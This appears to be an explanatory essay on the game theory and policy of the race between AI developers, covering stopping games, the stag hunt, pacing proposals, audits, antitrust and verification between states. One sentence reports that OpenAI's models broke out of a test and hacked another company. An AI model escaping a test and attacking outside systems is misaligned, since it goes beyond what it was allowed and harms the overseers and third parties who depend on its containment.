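All this assumes that each firm immediately sees when the other stops and knows that the other is rational. If news of a stop travels slowly, the firm that stops first falls behind for longer while the danger remains. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster. Even with fast detection, each firm would rather stop second, so both continue a little too long.

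Distrust can do more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. In the paper's illustration, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 25 percent. The table applies the paper's formulas to two levels of danger, treating one unit of time as a year and using a discount rate of 10 percent. The last column assumes that a firm takes two years on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

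| Chance of disaster in the first year of racing | Longest average detection delay at which stopping first pays, with full trust | Chance of a rational rival below which both always race |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 6 years | 44% |
| 63% | 15 years | 9% |

These are extreme dangers, and the exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. But with full trust the firms can tolerate very slow detection, and the more dangerous technology requires much less trust. At the higher level of danger, if each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is rational, two rational firms will race forever at most 4.4 percent of the time.

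Faster detection doesn't always help. It reassures a firm that stops first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. When each firm in the illustration thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, they can agree to stop together if news takes more than about 28 months to arrive. If the delay is between seven and 28 months, both would rather wait for proof, so neither stops. Below seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

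### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Many people who think an agreement is hopeless describe AI this way. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that being months behind could mean being permanently behind, so any treaty would be too easy to break. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because the victim can fire back, but a country whose rival secretly builds an obedient superintelligence can't retaliate. On this view, holding back makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent.

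The post replies that above a certain risk of doom, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. By the earlier calculation, this threshold is 10 percent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, no matter how bad losing would be. Ash's threshold of 50 percent would be right only if winning were as good as doom is bad.

But a stag hunt has a second equilibrium, in which both sides race, so each side still has to decide how far to trust the other. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, losing is as bad as winning is good, and doom is nine times as bad as losing.

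| Chance that the winner causes doom | Confidence in the other side needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 11% | 90% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

Just above the threshold, an agreement is possible in principle, but it requires almost complete confidence that the rival will cooperate. Ash's fear of losing raises the confidence required. If losing safely were no worse than a mutual pause, the figure in the middle row would fall from 44 to 29 percent. A low payoff for the loser therefore makes cooperation in a stag hunt harder to achieve, though it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. People who agree about the structure of the game could still disagree about whether to sign a treaty.

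Neither side wants a rule if the winner would gain more than the loser would lose and the risk of doom is very low. Both would then rather race than pause together.

### From an open letter to a speed limit

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, appeared in July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked another company. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The reason it gives, which also appears in the first table, is that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

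The letter's many signatories differ in their views on pacing and their reasons for signing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a plan is better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, values the letter for making the possible need for coordination common knowledge. That would help in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms stop only when they expect others to stop too.

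In September, Amodei proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Hassabis, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with the call to slow down, and that President Trump dismissed it. The Frontier Act, a bill already before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk".

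Two weeks later, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan describes it, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, create an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the companies have until December 31 to form the teams and hire the auditors. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

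The accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged, because each laboratory would gain as much as before by arriving a month earlier. In Gan's main scenario, if audits pushed every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the laboratories would also raise the share used for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the extra from computing power that had served customers. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if there were also a common rule on speed.

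A fall of 21 percentage points is still a lot for a measure that doesn't slow anyone down. The model also doesn't measure how well audits work. A speed limit would need people inside the companies who could tell whether anyone was breaking it. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pace development, so the accord's auditors may be most useful as preparation for a stricter rule.

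Gan finds that the race would also slow as much as under a common rule if every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some work private, which restores part of the head start. Their publications also reach foreign rivals.

On November 30, Amodei proposed a speed limit in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which sets out five principles for legislation. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that the principles include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

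The comparison is apt because the wait would delay research more as AI does more of the work. Suppose a new model makes researchers twice as fast as they were with the old one, and they could build the next model in six months if they switched at once. If they have to keep using the old model for the first 60 to 90 days, the work takes seven to seven and a half months. Now suppose the new model makes them ten times as fast, and the next model would take only 20 days if they switched at once. The same wait extends that to between 74 and 101 days.

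Critics think the proposal is much too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) ridicules the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted for itself. In the 20-day example, a 14-day wait would lengthen a generation to about 33 days, less than half of what the shortest proposed legal wait would achieve.

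### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Others suspect that the companies want rules to keep competitors out. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, who argues that laboratories with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. Axios, in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture".

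The charge is plausible where a rule costs every company the same amount of money. A $50 million audit would take less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million. The Frontier Act would avoid some of this disparity by basing its requirements on a company's revenue and resources.

Two of Amodei's positions also count against the charge. thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law shouldn't protect a company from liability. An incumbent seeking protection would normally oppose both. Still, a rule can both favour incumbents and reduce danger. Gan's laboratories race less hard when there are fewer of them, so keeping out a newcomer could make everyone safer while leaving customers worse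 off.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down can face antitrust claims. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one.

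Economic analysis alone doesn't refute the subscribers' worry. The common rule in Gan's model sets the pace that maximizes the laboratories' joint payoff, and a cartel would choose its pace the same way. The laboratories gain by avoiding a catastrophe rather than by raising prices, but a court would have to tell these motives apart. Gan suggests separating agreements on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. A law that set the pace would avoid most of the difficulty, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

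### Checking a rival state

No legislature can bind both the United States and China, so a rule covering both would depend on whether each could see what the other is doing. Gan points out that even if everyone complies equally, they all have the same reason to cheat, since a secret advance still improves the cheater's odds.

How good the checking has to be depends on how decisive a head start is. Suppose two equally matched states stop development, one secretly resumes, and the other resumes as soon as it finds out. The cheater's head start is then the time it went undetected.

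| Time before detection | Cheater's chance of winning, k = 0.075 per month | Cheater's chance of winning, k = 0.5 per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 52% | 62% |
| 3 months | 56% | 82% |
| 12 months | 71% | nearly 100% |

At the lower value, a state gains little from a violation that inspectors catch within three months, and even a small risk of disaster could deter it. At the higher value, detection within three months is far too slow. Aschenbrenner's objection that a state could easily break out of a treaty is therefore strongest if a few months' lead would be decisive.

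An evaluator with an employee's access to a company could quickly notice that a forbidden training run had started. Neither government seems likely to give the other's inspectors such access, since they would also learn how the models work. Even American companies are finding it difficult to give evaluators this much access. According to thezvi, the evaluators they have admitted get less access than an employee would, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

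Amodei notes that the White House has so far arranged something more modest with China, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline can't show whether anyone is racing, but a frank report of an accident could convince the other side that the danger is real. In both the stag hunt and Fudenberg and Koh's model, the two sides need less trust in each other when they perceive a greater danger.

### Changing the price of safety

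A government could also let developers choose their own level of safety and instead change what they pay for their inputs. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager model developers that buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If the price of computing power rises, every developer pays more, so the increase doesn't change who is ahead.

Whether this makes AI safer depends on how much harder systems are to make safe as they become more capable. Suppose safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing used for them, and the odds of avoiding a disaster start at four to one, or 80 percent. Suppose also that a higher price leads developers to halve their use of computing for both. If each 1 percent of extra performance makes the odds of safety 2 percent worse, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 85 percent, because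 the systems are less capable and so easier to control. If it makes the odds only 0.5 percent worse, the chance falls to 77 percent, because the loss of safety work outweighs the benefit of less capable systems. The two effects cancel out at 1 percent.

Subsidizing a single developer does change who is ahead, and the effect on risk depends on the size of the subsidy. If it is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the subsidized developer can concentrate on safety and the risk of disaster falls towards zero. A moderate subsidy can increase the risk by narrowing the gap between developers or by pushing the one that falls behind to take less care over safety.

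If one developer fears a disaster more than the other, it is often better to subsidize the less fearful one. That developer then feels less pressure to cut safety, and its more careful rival won't cut much safety to keep up. These results come from solving the model for many sets of numbers, not from a general proof, and they assume that a developer values performance only for its effect on winning.

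The subsidies in the model pay for computing power that a developer can use as it likes. A grant reserved for safety can also end up funding performance, because the developer can move its own money. A developer that already spends $1 billion on safety and receives a $400 million safety grant can cut its own contribution to $600 million and spend the freed $400 million on performance. To reduce the alignment tax without also financing the race, the government would have to require safety spending beyond what the developer had already planned, and auditors would have to work out how much it had planned to spend.
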